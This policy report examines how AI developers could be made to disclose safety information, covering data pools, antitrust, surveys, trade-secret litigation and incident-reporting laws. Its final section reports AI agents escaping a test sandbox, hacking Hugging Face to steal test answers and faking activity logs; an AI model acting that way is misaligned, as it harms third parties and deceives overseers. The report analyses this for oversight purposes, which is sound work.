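Outsiders can help find bad descriptions even though they can't see the secrets. Ellis and Liskow discovered the missing PFAS by comparing two public numbers, but EPA turned down their request for the names. Hattingh points out that federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition the government to challenge a company's secrecy claim. A similar right would let a researcher who noticed such a gap in an AI developer's reports ask for a review of the secrecy claim.

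## Surveys of companies and their staff

Companies often give a neutral collector figures that they wouldn't give each other. Chip makers have pooled sales data this way since the 1980s, and banks have pooled data on their losses since 2002. AI developers mostly get questionnaires from researchers, who publish the answers under each company's name. A developer can read its rivals' answers without sending its own, so it has less reason to reply.

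### How chip makers pool their sales figures

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) is a non-profit with 50 member companies. WSTS's *Semiconductor market insights* (2024) describes how it handles a member's figures:

1. Each month the member enters its sales, by value and number of units, in an online form.
2. A data collection agent for the region checks the figures, asks the member about anything odd and removes its name.
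3. A worldwide agent adds up the regional data and prepares the reports.
4. Members can read the reports less than a month after submitting their figures.

WSTS itself never receives a member's figures, according to WSTS's *Information Management*. The worldwide agent also adds estimates for companies that don't take part.

Members have to contribute data to benefit. Under WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, members that submit on time receive reports. The reports cover more than 150 products in four regions, so even a specialised company can compare itself with its market. Membership is cheap, costing between $450 and $26,000 in 2025, depending on revenue (WSTS's *Membership*).

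Trade associations sell some of the reports to outsiders, and the headline totals are public. The World Semiconductor Council, which brings together the industry's national associations, used WSTS data to put global chip sales in 2025 at $795.6 billion (*Joint Statement*, 2026).

The pool works less well for products that only a few companies make. AMD left WSTS in late 2011 and Intel soon followed. EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS* reported that the two made about 90% of microprocessors, and that some analysts thought Intel saw little value in the data after AMD left. Suppose Intel sold 82 of every 100 microprocessors, AMD 8 and other companies 10. Without AMD's figures, Intel would have learned almost nothing about its main rival, and the other companies would have received a total that was mostly Intel's sales.

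One analyst thought the departures could make WSTS unviable as a source of monthly data. WSTS survived, probably because most of its product categories still had enough contributors. In an undated post, Semico Research named Qualcomm, Broadcom, Apple and Altera as other companies that didn't report. Together with Intel and AMD, these companies earned more than a quarter of the world's chip revenue.

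An industry association ended its survey of chip factories' capacity in 2012 after two manufacturers withdrew. TSMC stopped contributing in 2011 because it regarded detailed capacity figures as trade secrets. Its Taiwanese rival UMC then left because the figures for Taiwan's contract chip makers would have come from "a data pool of one". The survey's coverage fell from 70% of world capacity to 57% (EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012)). Frontier AI has so few developers that one or two departures could end a similar survey.

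### How banks pool their losses

ORX, a non-profit owned by its members, collects data on banks' losses from operational failures such as fraud, computer breakdowns and legal mistakes. These losses are more embarrassing to disclose than sales figures. ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* has more than 80 participating banks and covers losses of over €500 billion. Banks submit data four times a year in a standard format and can see each other's losses, but not which bank reported them.

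A bank that has never suffered a certain kind of fraud can use the pool to estimate how much such a fraud might cost. International banking rules agreed in 2004 gave banks another reason to want the data. A bank that used its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses had to take other banks' losses into account. AI regulators could create a similar incentive by requiring developers to consider other companies' incidents in their risk assessments.

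ORX also has enough data to hide most individual events. According to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, 36 institutions reported 63,554 losses worth €21.8 billion in its first five years, an average of about 1,800 losses per institution and €343,000 per loss. A loss of several billion would still be easy to recognise, because newspapers would have reported it.

The public sees much less than the banks do. Only members can use the global data, though most financial firms can subscribe to regional versions (ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange*). ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) reports that losses were the lowest in five years. The public can learn the trend from this summary, but not which failures a particular bank keeps repeating.

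### What competition law allows

Competitors that know each other's prices and plans can keep prices high without making an explicit agreement. A pool of safety information could cause a similar problem. If developers learned that none of their rivals spent more than two weeks testing a model, they could all test for less time at little risk to themselves.

Industry bodies therefore restrict what their members discuss. WSTS tells companies at its meetings not to exchange information on future prices, inventories or the balance of supply and demand. SEMI, the trade association for makers of chip equipment, warns members in its *Antitrust Reminder* against even appearing to discuss their own companies' prices.

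For about 30 years, American companies also had an official "safety zone". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wrote it for surveys of prices and wages in health care, but companies in other industries relied on it too. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

- A third party ran the survey.
- The data were more than three months old.
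- At least five companies contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Readers could not identify any company's figures.

A total of AI developers' compute would probably have failed the 25% limit on any one contributor's share. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the five leading developers' combined capacity and Google DeepMind about 26%. The same total easily passes the p% rule, which only tests whether one contributor could closely estimate another's figure. Five contributors have an average share of 20%, so the 25% limit leaves little room for a large one.

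A survey outside the zone wasn't automatically illegal. Companies can no longer rely on the zone, because the Justice Department withdrew its support for it in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. A Justice Department official argued that pricing algorithms and machine learning had made old data more useful to competitors.

That September the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures on prices, costs and output from chicken, pork and turkey processors. Its reports left out the processors' names, but the department alleged that readers could often work them out and that processors used the reports to raise prices. The department also complained that Agri Stats sold the reports to processors but not to the supermarkets and restaurants that bought their meat. Agri Stats denied breaking the law. In May 2024 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

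Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI developers could breach competition law by sharing information directly, so they need a third party to do it for them. Using a third party does not remove the legal risk, since Agri Stats was one itself. The risk also depends on what the reports contain and who receives them. A report on a new way to defeat models' safeguards would be fairly easy to defend, because it has little to do with prices. Detailed figures on compute costs would be much riskier, especially if only the developers could see them.

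Before starting a survey, developers could ask the Justice Department for its view of the plan through a procedure called a business review. Congress could offer firmer protection by exempting such surveys from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that shared information about cyber threats for security purposes.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, announced that all its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers exploitable flaws, such as a way around a model's safeguards; threats, such as attempts to misuse or break into models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

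The Forum's information sharing works more like a warning system than a survey. Members share what they think others need to know, rather than all answering the same questions at regular intervals. If Meta shares nothing for six months, the others can't tell whether it found nothing or withheld what it found. The Forum also can't use these warnings to calculate how common a type of failure is.

Outsiders know little about how much members have shared. The agreement is private, and it doesn't include xAI or the Chinese developers. The Forum could publish the number of warnings in each category once a year without revealing their contents. This would at least show whether members were using the agreement.

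### Questionnaires that name the companies

Three public questionnaires give a better idea of what AI developers are willing to say:

| | Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Hiroshima reporting framework, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | University researchers | Future of Life Institute | OECD |
| Approached | 23 companies | 9 companies | Any organisation could take part |
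| Answered | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| Scoring | 100 indicators | Letter grades from seven experts | None |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, regardless of whether the information reflects well on them. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the seven companies that submitted reports, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public information.

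In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report that companies' average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The rise is good evidence that asking companies for information can work. In 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and they made information public for the first time on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed how much compute they had used.

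The fall is harder to interpret because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the list of indicators, set a higher standard for some of them, and scored some new companies, including xAI, which got only 14. But some companies clearly did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model. It gave no such figure in 2025, but still came in the top three.

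The companies said least about their training data, their training compute, how customers use their models and how that use affects the economy. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. The companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests.

IBM scored 95, which suggests that large companies can disclose much more than they usually do. However, IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have fewer secrets that frontier developers would want. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. Similarly, sellers in Lizzeri's model of certifiers pay mainly to avoid being the only one without a certificate.

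### What the safety survey asked

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies' safety practices as well as their openness. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, sent nine developers a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied.

Five of eight companies had answered the previous survey (Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). The number of respondents stayed at five, because Meta started answering and xAI stopped. The response rate fell from 63% to 56% only because the institute added Mistral, which didn't reply.

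Every company that replied in 2026 got a higher overall score than every company that didn't, though Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.88 to 0.87 and both got a D-. The unraveling theory predicts this if the safest companies have the most to gain from disclosure. But the institute also gives credit for answering the survey, and its experts have less evidence about companies that don't answer, so we can't tell from the grades whether those companies are less safe or just less open. A company can also be open without responding, as Anthropic was in the transparency index. It didn't submit a report, but it disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did and more.

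Even the companies that replied skipped some questions. Only two companies answered each of the three questions about using models internally. One had completed outside safety tests before many of its staff began using its model, and the other afterwards. Only one company said whether it sets deadlines for investigating whistleblowers' reports. A blank isn't necessarily a refusal, since a published policy may already answer the question, but outsiders would struggle to find these facts elsewhere.

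Some of the answers were unflattering. The institute asked whether a written policy required the company to notify authorities if tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release. One company said it had no such policy, while another said it would have to tell a regulator. Google DeepMind said it would "aim to share" relevant information with governments. These answers suggest that precise multiple-choice questions can reveal more than a company's usual public statements.

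Other answers revealed very little. In the previous survey, xAI said it had commissioned outside tests of its model but didn't name the testers (Future of Life Institute). Outsiders therefore couldn't ask the testers what they had found or check that the tests had happened. The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true.

### The OECD's reporting framework

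The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a questionnaire based on a code of conduct that the G7 governments agreed in 2023 during their "Hiroshima process". Organisations describe in their own words how they identify risks, protect their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the 20 that took part in the first round in 2025.

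The OECD's framework has no meaningful response rate, because any organisation that develops advanced AI can volunteer to take part. The OECD publishes the answers without grading them, which probably makes the framework more attractive to companies that dislike rankings but also lets them answer vaguely. A developer can answer that it "regularly tests for serious risks" without saying what it tested or what it found.

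A shared questionnaire is useful for comparing companies' policies. The OECD's September 2025 analysis of answers to one such questionnaire was one of the first comparisons of how AI companies govern themselves and manage risk. That questionnaire is much less useful for measuring how risks are changing, because the answers contain few figures to compare from year to year.

All three questionnaires produce public answers, but under new laws and voluntary commitments, companies increasingly give information to governments and other selected recipients. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public disclosure does. The two can work together if the recipients of private information publish some of what they learn.

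### Publishing test results without naming models

The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* that describes overall trends without identifying which model got which score. The first edition came out in December 2025 and drew on tests of more than 30 models. Developers had given the institute access to some of them before release.

Models could complete about 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and about 50% in 2025. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this was becoming harder. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of getting one model to help with biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later.

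These results are more reliable than companies' answers to a questionnaire, because the institute ran the tests itself. They are also specific enough to inform policy. A government can see that hacking skills are improving quickly and that better safeguards are possible.

But a business choosing between two models can't tell whether it is buying the ten-minute one or the seven-hour one, and the developer with weak safeguards avoids the embarrassment that might make it improve. Leaving out the names also doesn't fully protect developers, because if a chart shows the best score at each date, a reader who knows which models were leading at the time can guess whose score it is.

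### Whether promises of confidentiality make people more candid

Statistical agencies assume that people answer more honestly if they trust a promise of confidentiality. The survey researcher Eleanor Singer tested this in an American experiment, published in 1978, by varying the promise people received. Those promised complete confidentiality were somewhat more likely to answer sensitive questions.

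Singer, Dawn Von Thurn and Esther Miller reviewed the experiments on assurances of confidentiality in 1995. They found that the assurances improved responses to sensitive questions, but only slightly, and made little difference otherwise.

In experiments that Singer, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and Norbert Schwarz published in 1992, people who read an elaborate assurance of confidentiality were less willing to take part in a survey than those who read a short one or none. The elaborate assurance seems to have made them expect more threatening questions.

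These experiments tested individuals answering for themselves, so they provide little evidence of how an AI company would respond. A company's lawyers would read the promise closely, check what the law allowed and perhaps negotiate changes. They would care more about whether a court could order the collector to hand over the answers than about the promise's tone. The cryptocurrency miners who fought the Energy Information Administration's survey are probably a better guide to companies' behaviour, though one dispute is weak evidence. The experiments are more relevant to surveys of a company's staff.

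### Letting people hide their own answers

Randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, prevents even the surveyor from knowing whether any one person's answer is true. Suppose a surveyor wants to know how many employees have seen a colleague skip a required safety check. Each employee tosses two coins in private. If both land heads, the employee gives the opposite of the true answer. Otherwise the employee answers truthfully, so each answer has a 0.75 probability of being true.

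If the true rate is 20%, the surveyor should expect 35% of people to say yes. This is three quarters of the 20% who have seen a skipped check, plus one quarter of the 80% who haven't. The surveyor can work backwards:

Estimated rate = (share answering yes − 0.25) / 0.5

If 35% of employees answer yes, the estimate is that 20% have seen a skipped check. Only 43% of those who answered yes have seen one, so nobody can safely blame any one of them. This method provides differential privacy with an ε of about 1.1, and the noise is added before the employee submits the answer.

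Randomised response gives a less precise estimate than direct questions. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they used AI at work. In a survey of that size, if the true rate were 20%, randomised response would have a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for direct questions if everyone told the truth. Randomised response needs nearly six times as many people to be equally precise.

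With five companies, the standard error is about 43 points. Even if those five are the whole industry, so that there is no error from sampling, the coins alone contribute about 39 points. These are the only estimates the surveyor could get:

| Companies answering yes | Estimated share of companies |
|---|---|
| 0 | −50% |
| 1 | −10% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 70% |
| 4 | 110% |
| 5 | 150% |

Four of the six figures are impossible and none is the true one, 20%, so the method is useless for surveying frontier developers. It is quite practical for surveying their employees.

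The method also depends on people following the instructions. Some will refuse to say yes when the true answer is no, because it feels like a false confession. If 10% of employees ignored the coins and always said no, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 13%. Reviews have found that the method usually gets closer to the truth than direct questions do, but that people still under-report embarrassing behaviour.

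### When to ask staff instead of companies

Asking staff works best for finding out whether a company follows its own rules. Suppose a developer says that it monitors all internal use of its models. Hundreds of employees know whether they have used a model without monitoring, and if 20% of them say they have, the developer's statement is wrong or out of date. Employees can also say whether managers discourage them from raising concerns, which a company is unlikely to report about itself.

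Companies are a better source than their employees for figures on compute, spending and the number of incidents. Most employees don't know these figures, and ten people might report the same incident.

Employees can also be honestly mistaken. Respondents to METR's survey estimated on average that AI had made their work 1.6 to 2.1 times as valuable. But in an earlier METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. METR's later review of Anthropic's own staff survey also involved self-reported judgments of this kind. A surveyor will get more reliable answers by asking whether something happened last month than by asking how safe the company is.

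The results also depend on who replies. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, 200 of them answer, and 40 say they have seen a skipped check. That is 20% of those who answered, but the true rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 4% to 84%. An outside surveyor usually has no list of employees from which to draw a random sample. The company could supply one, but it would then know whom the surveyor had contacted.

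Employees who answer a survey take a bigger risk than their company does. If a surveyor divided 200 answers among ten teams and four levels of seniority, the average group would contain only five people, and a manager might recognise who gave an answer. An employee who described a secret training method in a comment box could also face a lawsuit. Surveyors can reduce these risks by publishing only company-wide or industry-wide results, asking yes-or-no questions, and telling people not to answer on a work computer.

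Employment contracts are a harder obstacle to overcome. In the safety survey, one company told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators. Another said it used no clauses that would deter staff from raising safety concerns. The institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but thought the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

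A government survey would usually be safer for staff than a university's. But one company's policy protects disclosures to agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations", which might not include a purely statistical agency. Even if that agency promised never to use the answers against anyone, employees might still break their contracts by replying. A law that set up such a survey would need to protect employees who reply, as well as limit how their answers are used.

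## What courts have ruled on forced disclosure

A US company can argue that forcing it to reveal a trade secret takes its property. The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that this protection covers trade secrets.

If the government seizes property outright, it has to pay the owner. When a regulation only reduces the property's value, courts usually weigh how much the owner loses, what the government is trying to achieve, and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the government would not interfere. In trade secret cases, the outcome has depended mostly on what the company could reasonably expect.

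### Monsanto's pesticide data

The 1984 case was *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. To sell a pesticide in the United States, Monsanto had to register it with the government and submit its formula and the results of safety tests. Congress changed the rules on secrecy twice, and the Court considered each period separately. A later ruling on drug companies, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh and Bea, 2025), summarises the result:

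| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Could publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | Nothing about disclosure | No |
| 1972–1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets | Yes |
| After 1978 | EPA could publish health, safety and environmental data, even if secret | No |

Before 1972, Monsanto had no explicit promise of secrecy, and the Court thought a pesticide maker should have realised that the government might one day publish its data. Between 1972 and 1978, it had such a promise. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell in the United States, though it could have kept its secrets by selling only abroad.

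The pesticide law survived the Court's ruling, although Hattingh describes the Court as striking down part of it. Monsanto could claim payment from the federal government for a broken promise of secrecy, but it could not stop publication. If Congress promised AI developers secrecy and later authorised publication of their old filings, they might likewise be able to claim money but not prevent publication.

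### Tobacco ingredients and drug prices

A Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them if this could reduce risks to public health. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the state. Nobody had promised the companies secrecy, but according to Hattingh, the court found that they could reasonably expect it because American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret. For example, federal law let them file a combined list that named neither companies nor brands.

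The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and Oregon, took a different view in *Stolfi*. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases. The state can post trade secrets on its website only if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets, and Oregon had published none of them. An industry association argued that any use of the public-interest exception without payment would be unconstitutional.

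Judges Koh and Bea disagreed with the association. Drug companies that choose to sell in Oregon know the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. Oregon's trade secret law had contained a public-interest exception since 1987, so companies had little reason to expect complete secrecy. The court rejected only the claim that every possible disclosure would be a taking, so a company could still sue over a particular secret.

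xAI, the developer of the Grok models, supported the drug companies' appeal to the Supreme Court. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) points out that pesticides and tobacco were heavily regulated too, yet courts protected those companies' secrets. This is a fair reading of *Philip Morris* but a weaker one of *Monsanto*, where the protected data came with an explicit promise. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to hear the case. It does this for only about a dozen petitions a term, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*.

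### xAI's lawsuit over training data

In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, the state's law on training data summaries. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without payment, forced it to speak, and was too vague to follow. The next day xAI published a short summary that it said gave away no secrets, but it feared that full compliance would require it to disclose more.

xAI says its secrets lie in which datasets it chooses and how it uses them. It argues that publication would amount to outright seizure or, failing that, an unjustified regulation of its property. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions, that xAI hasn't identified a secret it would have to publish, and that an AI company should have expected regulation.

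AB 2013 covers models released since January 2022, and developers can't undo those releases. Hattingh therefore thinks it is harder for the state to argue that those developers chose to accept the terms.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains the ruling. xAI could sue because California hadn't ruled out enforcing the law against it. Bernal also accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret in principle, but xAI's arguments on its takings claim were mostly about the AI industry in general. xAI admitted that many companies' datasets overlap, and never said that its own were unique or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Bernal thought it was too early to find the law vague, and noted that xAI used "dataset", a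 word it had called unclear, throughout its own complaint.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the arguments on 18 November. It hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now. Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so no court has made a final ruling on any of xAI's claims, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

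### Whether a summary can reveal a secret

On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That depends on how much detail the account contains.

AB 2013 requires a high-level summary of datasets that includes their "sources or owners", which could mean a general description or a specific name. Suppose a developer has licensed a small publisher's archive of repair manuals, and its models have become unusually good at diagnosing mechanical faults. Rivals would learn very little from a summary that mentions "licensed technical documents", but if it named the publisher, they could license the same archive.

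Developers have so far chosen the vaguer reading. OpenAI's summary lists broad categories such as public material, data from partnerships, information from users, and synthetic data (Popular AI). xAI's summary is also broad. If summaries like these are enough, xAI's takings claim should fail, since xAI itself says its summary reveals no secrets. But if California can require developers to name every source, some probably do have secrets to lose.

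xAI could strengthen its case by describing one real secret and showing which of the law's questions would expose it. Courts often let companies file such details under seal, so it wouldn't have to tell its rivals.

### The free speech claim

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, which companies share. Under the most demanding test, strict scrutiny, a state must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is closely tailored to it. Laws about commercial speech face easier tests. Bernal thought AB 2013 probably fell into this category because it helps people compare AI products. He applied intermediate scrutiny, which asks whether a law directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but it had to show that it was likely to.

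xAI wants courts to limit the easier tests to speech such as advertising. LawAI, a research institute that works on AI law, warns that this would call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. Both laws exempt trade secrets, so they have little to fear from a takings claim. But a developer can object to compelled speech even when it reveals no secrets. For AI safety, the free speech claim may therefore matter more than the takings claim.

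*Stolfi* suggests that this risk could be reduced by having developers file the information with the state, which would then publish it. The Ninth Circuit considered this less of a burden on companies than having to publish the information themselves. AB 2013 instead makes developers post the summaries on their own websites.

A court can also block only part of a disclosure law. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

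### Whether secrets stay with the government

A developer may be willing to show a federal regulator documents it won't publish, but anyone can request those documents under the federal Freedom of Information Act. The Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Courts used to ask whether releasing commercial information would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much money individual shops received from food stamps. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether information can be confidential without that assurance.

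A developer's unpublished compute figures would probably pass this test if the agency had promised to protect them. Under the same test, Tesla's habit of secrecy helped keep its crash narratives from the public.

Harm may still matter, because a 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York interpreted this to mean harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. Some other judges have treated the loss of confidentiality itself as enough harm.

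The Act covers only federal agencies. States have their own public-records laws, and some are less protective. Oregon's, for example, protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure.

Congress may see secrets that a developer gives to a federal agency, even if the public can't. The Freedom of Information Act gives agencies no authority to withhold records from Congress, and congressional committees can also subpoena companies directly. When Exxon tried to limit what the Federal Trade Commission could pass to Congress, a federal appeals court said in 1978 that judges must presume committees will act responsibly. But a committee can publish what it receives, and the Constitution protects its members from being sued over their legislative work.

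Trade secrets have no absolute protection from subpoenas in lawsuits. A judge weighs the requesting side's need for the information against the harm of revealing it, and often lets only that side's lawyers and experts see it. Someone suing a developer can usually demand the developer's records, so giving a copy to a regulator adds little risk of disclosure in a lawsuit. A report written for the regulator is riskier, because it may gather scattered admissions into one document. Developers would probably write more candid incident reports if a law protected those reports from subpoenas, as Congress protected companies' copies of census forms after *St. Regis*.

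### Whether today's exemptions will limit future laws

Hattingh worries that generous exemptions for AI trade secrets will make it harder to require disclosure later. If laws keep letting developers redact any trade secret, a court may eventually decide that developers had a reasonable expectation of secrecy, as one did for the tobacco companies.

He proposes adding a public-interest exception now. Under it, a developer couldn't redact a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact information to protect public safety or national security. A law could also list secrets that always stay protected, such as model weights.

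Hattingh proposes that a state's attorney general review companies' redactions. This review could be optional or compulsory, or an independent body could do it instead. He thinks that without any review, the exception might not change what companies redact. But he considers the exception more important than the review, because it would affect what companies can reasonably expect even if nobody enforced it.

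*Stolfi* supports this argument, because Oregon's 1987 exception helped the state defend a law passed in 2018. But *Monsanto* suggests that generous exemptions are easier to reverse than Hattingh fears. Congress promised secrecy in 1972 and withdrew the promise in 1978, after which the government could publish new submissions without paying compensation.

Much depends on the date at which a court measures the company's expectation. In *Monsanto*, the court considered the law in force when the company submitted its data, whereas Hattingh, in describing xAI's case, considers when the company developed the information. Legislators can change the rules for all future filings if the submission date matters, but if the development date matters, a generous exemption could protect a training method for as long as it stayed valuable. Legislators could reduce that risk by stating in the law that its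 exemption creates no right to secrecy under later laws.

xAI's brief against Oregon's exception contains most of what a developer might say against Hattingh's. Publication destroys a secret's value permanently, and publication in one state destroys it in all the others. A company deciding whether to pay for research can't predict what officials will later consider to be in the public interest. xAI also argues that if the public benefits from a disclosure, the public should bear the cost.

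Hattingh's exception is narrower than Oregon's because it covers only catastrophic risks, although developers and officials could still disagree about what it takes to keep the public "reasonably informed". xAI's point that publication is permanent is harder to answer. Hattingh acknowledges in his discussion of AB 2013 that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public's need. An exception could therefore require the state to try confidential review first, and to publish the secret only if reviewers couldn't explain the danger without revealing it.

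How much developers would lose from publication is still unknown, because the courts ruled on whether disclosure was lawful and didn't measure the harm. A safety test Monsanto submitted in 1971 could have been as useful to a rival as one from 1975, but only the later test had legal protection. Neither the Massachusetts case nor the Oregon case shows what publication would have done, because Massachusetts lost in court before it could publish the tobacco companies' ingredients and Oregon hasn't used its exception. A company that claimed compensation after its secret was disclosed would provide better evidence, because it would have to prove how much value it had lost.

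## What AI reporting laws have produced

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make frontier developers tell a government office about serious AI incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with it. By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU had published an incident report or a count of those it had received.

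| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Generally above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for first incident report | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
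| Public access to incident reports | Exempt from records requests | Exempt from records requests | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| What companies may leave out of published documents | Trade secrets and details that could harm security or public safety | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

### What California's developers file

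An incident report under SB 53 can be very short. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Developers file through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

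Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these assessments, so a developer that investigates less has less to report, much as in Polinsky and Shavell's model of product testing.

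The public can't obtain either kind of report through a records request. The state may pass incident reports to legislators, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, though it may redact them first, according to CalMatters (2025).

Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. If they redact anything, they have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. They don't have to send the original to the state, so nobody routinely checks whether the redactions were justified.

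The published documents have already been useful. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputed this. The company had published a framework before the law existed, but under SB 53 a developer that doesn't follow its own framework can be fined up to $1 million.

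Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations.

### An attack that didn't count as an incident

The first big test of SB 53's incident reports came in the summer of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible. It had been testing their hacking skills in a sealed environment, with some safeguards turned off. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

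California's definition of a "critical safety incident" has four categories, and three of them require physical injury or enormous damage. The fourth covers deceptive models, but only if the incident meets three conditions at once. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found reasons to doubt each of them:

| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
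| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may just have used every means available |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test was meant to measure hacking, not attacks on real companies | It happened during a test |
| It showed materially higher catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complex attack without instructions | Nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited |

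At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Later that month, METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. That finding makes the case for deception much stronger, though the third condition would still be hard to meet.

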